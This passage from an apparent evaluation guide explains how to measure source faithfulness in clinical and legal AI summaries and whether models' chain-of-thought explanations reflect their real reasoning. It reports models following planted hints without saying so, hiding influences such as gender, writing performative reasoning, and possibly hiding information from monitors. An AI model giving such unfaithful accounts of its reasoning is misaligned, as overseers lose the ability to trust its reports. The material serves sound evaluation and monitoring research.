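| Missing clotting test | 25 |
| **Harm-weighted score** | **56** |

Correcting both false claims would raise the assistant's precision to 100% but lower the harm score only from 56 to 50. Even with weights of 1, 2 and 4, the omissions would account for 8 of 11 points.

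Researchers rarely analyse the risk to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which only one did. Consistent grading needs written rules. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 between two models that graded the severity of missing facts without a rubric, and 0.66 between two models that used one. The second pair was a different mix of models and graded a different set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole gain.

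### Finding what a summary leaves out

A judge model that is good at finding false statements may be little better than chance at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error. The judges' scores for telling the flawed note from the clean one ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Omissions are probably harder to detect because they leave no text for the judge to check.

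Reversing the question helped. The researchers had a model list the facts that the doctor and patient had established, then check whether the note contained each one. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 37%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, so the hospital should keep its doctors' lists for facts whose omission could do serious harm.

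A summary by the patient's own doctor isn't a reliable standard for checking the draft, though it would be easier to use. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had also written their own notes on those cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. The researchers concluded that the missing items were probably unimportant, but doctors can also share a habit of leaving out important information.

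Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on past hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record a doctor's summary would cover. For a new patient, a judge model checks whether the AI's summary covers the 100 sentences that the first model ranks highest. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 24 of the summaries both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission.

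However, both clinicians confirmed only 28% of the suspected omissions. They also saw a language model's short explanation beside each one, which may have influenced them. The study can't show how many omissions the method missed. The method would tend to miss facts that doctors usually leave out.

### Clinicians, entailment models and judge models

Clinicians' labels are the standard for judging a model's labels, but clinicians don't always agree. In the study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians labelled how fully a summary covered each of 300 sentences from patients' records, and they gave the same label 81% of the time (kappa 0.65). GPT-5-mini agreed with one clinician 71% of the time (kappa 0.45) and with the other 69% of the time (kappa 0.41). In 58 cases the two clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model. A third annotator agreed with the model in 26 of those cases,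 so some of the labels counted as the model's mistakes may have been correct.

Entailment models, which can also check reworded test cases, need little enough computation to run on every claim. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used one to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. Giving the summarising models extra medical knowledge raised the average faithfulness score by 0.013. The gain was statistically significant, but only human readers could show whether such a small gain matters. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports a more serious problem in legal work, where this kind of check can treat a source as support for a claim when the two only share a topic. Frontier language models made the same mistake.

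**Judge models** can look more accurate than they are. *VeriFact* (2025), a system that checks clinical text against the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of sentences in model-written summaries. But the records supported a large share of those statements. If 90% of claims are supported, a program that labels everything "supported" is right 90% of the time but finds none of the errors.

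A better measure is the F1 score for the errors alone, which is high only if the judge finds most errors and most of its warnings are right. *CARE* (2026) reports F1 scores for unsupported sentences of 0.31 to 0.56 between a model's labels and clinicians' labels, and 0.44 to 0.80 between the labels of different clinicians. These errors were rare, so the figures are imprecise.

For the hospital, the practical choice is to have a judge model label every claim and have doctors check a random sample. The sample has to include claims the judge marked "supported", because checking only the claims it flagged would not reveal the unsupported claims it missed.

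### Results on FACTS Grounding and in hospitals

Google's FACTS Grounding is a general benchmark of source faithfulness. Its 1,719 prompts, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), each include a document of up to 32,000 tokens and ask for a long answer based only on that document. The subjects include medicine and law. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the response properly addresses the request. Without the second condition, a model could do well by giving short, vague answers.

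*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) averaged the verdicts of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both scored below their predecessors, so a newer version isn't always more faithful.

The scores are a poor guide to the true share of faithful responses. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, 79% of which were grounded. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% of the ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 17% of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 68% and wrongly rejected 27%. At those error rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. The judges may also favour models from their own families,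 and using two judges reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

In hospitals, omissions seem to be a bigger problem than invented content. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians reviewed 292 pairs of summaries in a blinded comparison at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. The AI's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete, with a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the physicians'. Both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 85.3% of cases for the AI and 95.5% for the physicians.

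TechTarget, a trade publication, reports that physicians using a summarization tool in routine practice noted omissions in 25% of summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented information) in 2%. They judged 88% of the summaries to have no potential for harm. The omission rate is far below the 24 out of 25 in the study by Lin and colleagues, probably in part because the clinicians in that study had a list of suspected omissions to check. A hospital that relies on busy doctors to report omissions will therefore undercount them.

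### Checking a legal citation twice

A citation can fail in two ways. The case may not exist, or it may exist but not support the statement.

The result of the first check depends on how complete the database is. If a database lacks 10% of real cases, a lawyer who cites only real ones will appear to invent about 10% of them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) makes this point about reported hallucination rates in law. Evaluators should therefore search a second time before labelling a citation "fabricated".

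The second check requires someone to read the cited case. Suppose an assistant writes that a landlord may keep the deposit if a tenant gives late notice, and cites a real case about how quickly landlords must return deposits. The topic matches, but the case doesn't support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the status of the source. For example, a judgment may contain a sentence that matches the claim, but it doesn't support the claim if a higher court has since overruled it.

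The best-known evaluation of legal research tools is by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who registered their plan in advance and had legal experts check the answers. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), commercial tools that retrieve legal documents hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although suppliers had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. These figures include answers that cite real sources that don't support them, so they aren't rates of invented cases. The tools may have improved since, but a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* has recorded 2,203 cases of AI hallucinations in court, 1,264 of them in 2026.

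Software can help with a first screening. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, run as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 score of 55.0%. If both figures cover the same cases, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer would still have to read the flagged citations, and by reading only those would miss the errors that GPT-5 didn't find.

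The hospital needs both checks too. If the assistant cites page 140 for an allergy, the page has to exist and describe this patient's allergy, not her mother's.

### FaithEval's documents that contradict common knowledge

So far, a claim has counted as faithful if the source supports it. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, tested what happens when the source is incomplete, inconsistent or wrong. Their benchmark has about 4,900 questions in three groups:

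- **Unanswerable:** the document doesn't contain the answer, and the model should reply "unknown".
- **Inconsistent:** two documents give different answers, and the model should reply "conflict".
- **Counterfactual:** the document contradicts common knowledge, for example by describing wood as magnetic, and the model should give the document's answer.

The models were instructed to use only the information provided. In the counterfactual group, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a document, but when given a false document, it gave that document's answer only 47.5% of the time. Stronger models often did worse in this group. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores of 75.7% for the small Phi-3-mini and 41.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, and suggests that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. These results are dated,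 since all the models are from 2024 or earlier.

A model scores low in this group when it doesn't follow the instruction, but a hospital might prefer a model that refuses to repeat a false statement. The other two groups are less controversial. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a newer model, uses only those two and links them to legal work, where case files are often incomplete or contradictory.

### Repeating, correcting or reporting a wrong source

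Suppose a patient's record lists "methotrexate 10 mg daily" for rheumatoid arthritis. Doctors normally prescribe this drug once a week for arthritis, and taking it every day can be fatal. The assistant could do three things:

- **Repeat the source:** "She takes methotrexate 10 mg daily." This is faithful to the record, but the next doctor may prescribe a fatal dose.
- **Correct it silently:** "She takes methotrexate 10 mg weekly." This is probably what the doctor intended, but the record contradicts it. If the patient really has been taking the drug daily, she needs urgent care, and the correction hides that.
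- **Report the conflict:** "The record lists methotrexate 10 mg daily, but the usual schedule is weekly. Confirm what she takes."

The third sentence is clearly best here, but doctors would learn to ignore the assistant's warnings if it often flagged harmless discrepancies. The hospital therefore has to decide which conflicts the assistant should report, put that rule in its instructions, and score the outputs by it. Otherwise a tester could count any of the three sentences as a success after seeing the results.

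*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) shows that instructions can strongly affect how often a model repeats a false answer from its source. One test used 1,827 questions about real events before the models' training cutoffs, each with a passage supporting a false answer. One prompt let the models use their own knowledge when it conflicted with the passage. Another told them to check the passage and then answer from it or decline. The share of false answers that o4-mini repeated rose from 33.9% with the first prompt to 87.0% with the second. The share for GPT-5.1 rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and the model's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

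Repeating a false passage counts as an error in FutureBench but as a success in FaithEval's counterfactual group. Both scoring rules are reasonable because the benchmarks measure different things, but a buyer who compared their scores without knowing this would be misled.

A third prompt included a warning that the passage might be misleading and an instruction to put the model's own knowledge first. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that models had lost with the second prompt, depending on the model. Putting the model's own knowledge first would be a dangerous general rule for a hospital, because a model's training doesn't provide a patient's allergies. On newer events, about which the models usually had no knowledge, o4-mini still repeated 75.2% of the false answers with this prompt. In this study, a language model wrote the passages and graded the answers without human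 checks, so small differences deserve little weight.

The hospital's rule could separate facts about the patient from general medical knowledge:

| Situation | Required output |
|---|---|
| The record states a fact about the patient and nothing conflicts with it | Repeat the fact |
| Two documents disagree | Give both versions with their dates |
| An entry conflicts with medical knowledge and could cause serious harm | Give the entry, report the conflict and leave the decision to the doctor |
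| The record lacks a required fact | State that it isn't recorded |

The same rule applies to judge models, because they also have knowledge of their own. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared the faithfulness of texts based on true and false data. For the same texts, the measured penalty for false data was 0.049 points with one judge and 0.177 with another. Checks against human labels showed that the judges scored texts based on true data slightly more leniently.

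The test set should also include ordinary records without any conflict, because an assistant that reports conflicts in every record would pass every test where the record contains a wrong entry. When Ming and colleagues added the "conflict" instruction to questions with normal documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

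## Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

A tester can check a discharge summary against the patient's record, but there is no comparable record of how a model reached its answer. The model produces each word through billions of calculations that nobody can yet translate into a list of reasons, and asking it to explain itself only produces more text that needs testing. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a key limitation of their tests was having no separate knowledge of the model's real reasoning, so they could only look for particular ways in which the stated reasoning might be unfaithful.

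Testers therefore change something and see what happens to the answer or the explanation. What they can change depends on their access to the model:

| What the tester changes | Tests | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Hint tests, changed facts | Ordinary use of the model |
| The chain of thought | Early answering, inserted mistakes, paraphrase, filler text, removal of steps | The reasoning text, and a way to make the model answer from an edited version |
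| The model | Unlearning of steps | The model's parameters |

### How a hint test works

Hint tests go back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted cues in prompts and found that models followed them without mentioning them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a current version with four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer chosen at random.
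3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The score is

faithfulness rate = (switched answers with an acknowledged hint) / (all switched answers).

The test assumes that if a hint changed the answer, a faithful explanation must mention the hint. However, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

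The hospital can use the same method for its fourth claim, with the line about 17 visits as the hint. Suppose it adds the line to the records of 400 patients whom the invented assistant would otherwise admit. The assistant then advises discharge for 60 of them and gives the visits as a reason in 33 of those 60 explanations. The rate is 55% (Wilson interval 42% to 67%), far below the hospital's limit of 90%.

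An explanation shouldn't count as faithful just because it mentions the visits. If the line about visits changed the advice, then "She has visited 17 times, but this does not affect my advice" is false. Young's judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, therefore had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint.

### Results for 12 open-weight models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers on 498 exam and science questions. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer after being given a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained hardly any of the variation. The rates also depend on the classifier used to detect acknowledgments, since a different one gave 82.6% overall.

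The kind of hint mattered almost as much as the model:

| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question gave it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
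| Someone had taken it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The low rate for the professor's opinion is worrying for a hospital, because patient records are full of colleagues' opinions. A nurse's note that a patient "will probably stay" is more like the professor's opinion than like a stolen answer key.

Young also tried a sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and so tested for an order effect. It changed only 186 answers. Young left it out of the comparison because it adds no text for the model to acknowledge.

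Models acknowledged the hint much less often in the final answer than in the chain of thought. A simple keyword search found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt only asked models to select an answer, so some replies may have been too short to contain any reasons. The gap still matters if doctors see only the assistant's final explanation. The hospital then has to test that text, because a good score for the hidden chain of thought doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

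These percentages depend on how the test is designed. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study but 39% in an earlier one by Chen and colleagues, which also reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains part of the difference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that how a model receives a cue also affects the result. The hospital should therefore put the line about visits where it would normally appear in a record, not in the doctor's question.

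### Cases that hint tests leave out

The score covers only switched answers, so each model is graded on a different set of cases. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints far more often than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%), but it also followed them about twice as often (44.6% of hinted prompts against 22.4%). Multiplying the rate of following hints by the rate of not acknowledging them shows that both models followed a hint without saying so on roughly 14% of hinted prompts. A user who wants to avoid such answers would have little reason to prefer either model, so testers should report how often a model follows hints as well as how often it acknowledges them.

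A hint can also influence a model without changing its answer. If the model already favoured the hinted answer, the hint may have made it more certain, but a test that counts only changed answers leaves this case out. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that such a test can count a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as an influence, but not a rise from 1% to 49%.

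Some switches are only random variation, and a faithful explanation of those wouldn't mention the hint. Suppose the hospital reruns its 400 unchanged records and 12 recommendations switch from admission to discharge. If 12 of the 60 switches in the hint test were also random, the line about visits caused only 48. Even if all 33 explanations that cite the visits belong to those 48, the rate is 69%, so the assistant still fails.

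With more runs, a tester can remove most of the random cases. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe running each problem 30 times with a cue and 30 times without. They use 60% of the runs to decide whether the cue has a clear effect and score the model on the other 40%. Using the same runs for both would tend to select problems where chance had exaggerated the effect.

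Finally, a model can pass the test by mentioning everything. An assistant that copied the whole record into every explanation would never omit the 17 visits, so the hospital should also check how often explanations cite the visits when the line made no difference.

### Early answering

Early answering tests whether the model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer. The tester cuts the chain of thought off after each sentence, starting with no reasoning at all, and makes the model answer from what is left. The result at each point is the share of cases in which this answer matches the one the model gave after its full reasoning. For the invented assistant, the results are:

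| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same answer as with all of it | 50% | 55% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a curve, and the area under it is

0.2 × (0.50/2 + 0.55 + 0.65 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 1.00/2) = 0.74.

The score is the area over the curve, 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, however little of the reasoning the model was given. Higher scores mean the answer depended on more of the reasoning. The highest realistic score depends on the number of options. With only "admit" and "discharge", a model that guessed at random until the last step would match its final answer half the time and score 0.45, so 0.26 is more than half the realistic maximum.

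Lanham and colleagues introduced this test with a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. The model's scores ranged from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra problems. The model is long obsolete, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to run the test on the hospital's own cases.

A faithful explanation can score 0 because the test assumes that reasoning written after the answer is settled is less likely to have produced that answer. For example, an assistant might settle on admission as soon as it reads "oxygen 88%" and then correctly give the oxygen level as its reason. A high score doesn't prove faithfulness either, because the assistant could depend on its written reasoning and still leave out the 17 visits.

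Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compares how well forced answers predict the final answer with how well a monitor can predict it from the text up to the same point. If forced answers after 20% of the reasoning match the final answer in 90% of cases and the monitor is right in 60%, the text is 30 percentage points less predictive than the forced answers.

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can check whether it has settled on an answer without interrupting its reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this with nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and treated anything above 30% as a commitment to that answer. They then compared this with whether the written reasoning had reached the answer, and found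 that the two matched on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% came at steps where the internal estimate hardly changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, which supports the view that the model no longer needed them. But the estimate tracks only the correct answer, so it reveals less about how a model arrives at a wrong one.

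### Inserted mistakes, paraphrase and filler text

Lanham and colleagues also edited the reasoning in three other ways.

**Inserted mistakes.** Another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, such as "oxygen is 98%" instead of 88%. The tested model continues from there and gives a new answer. Testers can calculate an area-over-the-curve score as before, using the position of the mistake instead of the position of the cut. In the 2023 study, the scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.52 and ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as early answering did.

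Adding an error to a model's stated reasoning tests faithfulness on the assumption that a model that uses its reasoning will be misled. But the patient's record is still in the prompt, so a careful model could notice the error and return to the correct reading. That would lower its faithfulness score, even though a hospital would want the model to correct the error. The added errors also need checking, because some may be implausible. Lanham and colleagues judged about 80% or more of theirs to be plausible.

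It also matters what happens to the text after the mistake. *LIFT* (2025) describes a static version, in which the tester replaces step *i* and keeps all the later steps:

*s*ᵢ = log *p*(answer | question, original reasoning) − log *p*(answer | question, reasoning with step *i* replaced).

Suppose the assistant gives "admit" a probability of 0.95 with its original reasoning. After the change to "oxygen is 98%", the later sentence "She therefore needs admission" is still there, so the probability drops only to 0.90 and the score is log(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.05. If the assistant writes the later steps again, the probability might drop to 0.40, for a score of about 0.86. Keeping the original later steps isolates the changed sentence's direct influence, but it can hide its influence through later sentences.

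The paraphrase test checks whether a model hides information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a reader wouldn't notice it. Another model rewords the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the tested model then completes it. The score is the change in accuracy. If the paraphrase kept the meaning, a drop would suggest that the original wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. In 2023 tests, accuracy hardly changed. The test would miss information hidden in something that survives rewording, such as the order of the facts.

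**Filler text.** Writing before answering also gives a model more computation, which it could use for work that the text doesn't describe. To check for this, a tester replaces the chain of thought with rows of dots and compares accuracy with and without them. If the dots help, the model must be doing useful work that isn't in the text. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from the dots. This result doesn't rule out hidden work during ordinary writing, because rows of dots are unlike most of what the model saw in training.

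Zaman and Srivastava score filler text differently. They replace the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This is almost the same as the early answering test with all of the reasoning removed, so a buyer who sees a "filler text" score needs to know which version of the test produced it.

### Removing one step at a time

Early answering removes everything after a certain point, so it can't show which sentence mattered. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence at a time and ask the model to answer again. They also give it each sentence alone. If a chain of thought has *n* steps, then

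necessity = (steps whose removal changes the answer) / *n*

sufficiency = (steps that alone give the same answer) / *n*

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Suppose the assistant writes five reasoning steps. Deleting either of two steps changes its advice, and one step alone is enough to reproduce the original advice. Necessity is 2/5 = 0.4, sufficiency is 1/5 = 0.2, and the score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.32.

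Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models, including some of the strongest in early 2026, and call reasoning "decorative" when removing a step rarely changes the answer. On medical exam questions, removing a step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 8.8% on school mathematics and 0.1% when it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test assumes that a step the model uses can't be replaced by another. Suppose the assistant notes an oxygen level of 88% and a breathing rate of 35, either of which is enough to justify admission. Deleting one doesn't change the answer, even if the assistant used both. Two complete routes to the answer are enough to bring necessity down to zero, since deleting a single step always leaves one of them intact. This undermines the paper's argument that a necessity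 of 0.1% is implausible because it would require at least 1,000 independent routes. The model can also work out a deleted step again from the question.

The high scores need checking too. On the film reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.3% for necessity and 1.6% for sufficiency. There were only two possible verdicts, so guessing would match the original about half the time. A score of 1.6% therefore suggests that the model often gave no usable answer to the altered prompts. Testers should count missing answers separately from changed ones.

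Removing steps is still a cheap way to find sentences to examine more closely, at $1 to $2 per model and task. It can also complement a hint test. In a comparison of 100 examples, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found at least one consequential step in 58% of responses without a cue but in only 15% of those with one. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with models relying less on their written reasoning when they have a cue to follow.

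Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, instead compare how steps depend on each other in the text with how they depend on each other in the model. Suppose the assistant writes "frequent visitor", then "blood pressure is normal", then "she can go home because her blood pressure is normal". According to the text, the last step depends only on the blood pressure. If "frequent visitor" still makes the last step more predictable for the model once it has the blood pressure, the model is using a connection that the text leaves out. The unfaithfulness score is

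*D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂),

where *D*₂ is the information that steps get from their stated support and *D*₁ is what they get from other earlier steps. If *D*₁ is 0.5 and *D*₂ is 1.5, the score is 25%. It rose as intended when the researchers planted hidden connections. The method assumes that someone has correctly identified which steps support which, and that is hard to do for a long medical argument.

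### Comparing a fact's real effect with its claimed effect

A hint test gives a yes-or-no result for one planted cue. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each fact in a question influences the model's answer and compares this with how often the model's explanations present that fact as an influence. A second model lists the facts and writes versions of the question that each change or remove one fact. The tested model answers each version several times.

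The real effect of a fact is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the fact is changed, which Matton and colleagues measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The claimed effect is the share of explanations that present the fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across all facts. It is 1 if the claimed effects rise exactly in line with the real ones, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

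Here are some invented results for one patient. The example measures the real effect as the change in the share of runs that recommend admission, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Fact changed | Real effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oxygen level | 60 points | 90% |
| 17 visits | 45 points | 0% |
| Age | 10 points | 40% |
| Temperature | 2 points | 70% |

The correlation is 0.03, so the explanations are almost useless as a guide to what mattered. The table shows that this is because they understate the role of the visits and overstate that of the temperature. If 80% of the explanations cited the visits and nothing else changed, the correlation would be 0.75.

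In one of Matton and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. On medical questions, newer models such as GPT-4o also gave misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced their answers.

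Siegel and colleagues use the same idea with single words inserted into short texts. They measure a word's real effect by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. With two options, this equals the change in the probability of either one. Their results show why it matters to include facts that had no influence. On one set of common-sense questions, explanations by Llama 2 models seldom left out an inserted word that had changed the answer. But the explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned words that had not changed the answer almost as often, and the correlation between a word's effect and whether it was mentioned was below 0.1.

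The method assumes that the tester can change one fact without changing the others. This is difficult in medicine, where facts depend on each other. If a record gives an oxygen level of 98% but still describes blue lips, the assistant may react to the contradiction. A doctor should check the edited records, as with any directional edit. A correlation calculated from one patient's few facts is also very imprecise, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

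This is probably the most useful of the tests for the hospital, because it works without access to the chain of thought and shows which of the listed facts the explanations hide.

### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning doesn't delete what the model knows. If the assistant wrote "an oxygen level of 88% is dangerously low", it can recall that fact after the sentence is gone. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the knowledge from the model itself:

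1. Record the model's chain of thought and its answer, and split the reasoning into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one of the sentences less likely.
3. Check that the sentence has become less likely, and that the copy still gives the same answers to unrelated questions.
4. Ask the copy the original question without letting it reason first.
5. Repeat with a fresh copy for each sentence.

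The "hard" score for a chain of thought is 1 if unlearning any of its steps changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The "soft" score for a single step is

*p*(original answer | original model) − *p*(original answer | altered copy).

If unlearning a step lowers the probability of "admit" from 0.90 to 0.35, that step scores 0.55.

The test is valid only if the answer changed because the copy lost that piece of knowledge, not because the training damaged the copy in other ways, so the checks in step 3 are essential. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, unlearning made the target sentences 43% less likely on average, while 98.3% of answers to other questions stayed the same. The model's score on a general knowledge test went from 63.9% to 63.8%.

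Tutek and colleagues treat their overall score as a lower bound on faithfulness. If no answer changes after unlearning, the reasoning may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

The hospital could use this method only with a model whose parameters it can change, and only for general medical knowledge. The model can't unlearn a patient's oxygen level, because that information is in the prompt.

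In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. Without retraining the model, they switch these features off and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Some features that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and only the developer of a closed commercial model can run this test on it.

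### Monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which someone who reads a model's reasoning can predict a property of its behaviour, such as whether it will follow a forbidden cue. It doesn't require the reasoning to be completely faithful. For example, a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow a long multiplication that omits that step.

Guan and colleagues argue that safety monitoring does not require complete faithfulness, and that measuring it may be impossible. OpenAI has published monitorability results for GPT-5.4 and several earlier models, and plans to include them in the safety reports for its future frontier reasoning models. Buyers of its newest models are therefore more likely to find a monitorability score than a faithfulness score.

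A good monitorability score would be relevant to software that searches the assistant's reasoning for signs that the assistant used the number of visits, but it wouldn't show a doctor that "oxygen is 88%" was the real reason for a particular patient's admission.

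## Measuring the trade-off between faithful and effective reasoning

The assistant with the most accurate advice may not give the most faithful reasons. To find out whether improving one makes the other worse, a tester changes one thing, such as the reward used in training or an instruction in the prompt, and keeps the base model, the cases and the scoring the same. The tester records accuracy and reasoning faithfulness for each version, then crosses out every version that another one beats on both, since there is no good reason to choose it. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier. Among these, a more accurate version is always less faithful, so choosing one requires judging which property matters more.

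### The REMUL study

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, made such a comparison with Qwen3-14B, an open model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Their method, REMUL, rests on the hypothesis that reasoning is more faithful if other models can follow it:

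1. The model in training, called the speaker, writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. Software cuts the reasoning to the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Three listener models continue from each shortened version and give their own answers, without seeing the speaker's.
4. The speaker gets a point for each answer that matches its own, up to nine points.
5. A separate round of training then teaches the model correct answers, without training it on any particular reasoning text.

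Step 4 doesn't reward correctness. A speaker that leads every listener to the same wrong answer gets all nine points.

The researchers trained on 1,250 questions and tested on others, including 120 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In their hint test, the user suggests an answer.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Versions that beat it on both |
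|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original | 31.3% | 56.7% | REMUL |
| Faithfulness reward (steps 1–4) | 28.4% | 61.8% | None |
| Correctness reward | 34.5% | 53.8% | None |
| Combined reward | 28.9% | 52.4% | Original, correctness reward, REMUL |
| REMUL | 33.3% | 59.3% | None |

At face value, each single reward improved one property and worsened the other, while REMUL improved both. REMUL and the two single-reward versions make up the frontier.

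The combined reward performed poorly, and Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude from this that the two signals conflict. The weighting may also have contributed. Their formula can add nine points for matching answers but only three for a correct answer, so a different balance might have worked better.

The listeners' reward also may not measure faithfulness. The listeners see the question, so if it is easy they may reach the speaker's answer whatever its reasoning contains. A speaker could also earn the full reward by stating its answer in the first line. That would lower its early-answering score, but the score rose from 0.580 to 0.626 with REMUL, so this probably didn't happen often.

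A second faithfulness test also helps detect versions that have been trained to do well on the first. When the researchers rewarded a version for acknowledging hints, its acknowledgement rate rose to 71.2%, but its accuracy fell to 26.1% and its early-answering score to 0.503. It also became less sensitive to mistakes inserted into its reasoning. A tester who used only the hint test would have placed this version on the frontier as the most faithful. Testers should therefore choose between versions using a different test from the one used in training.

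### Testing the differences against 120 questions

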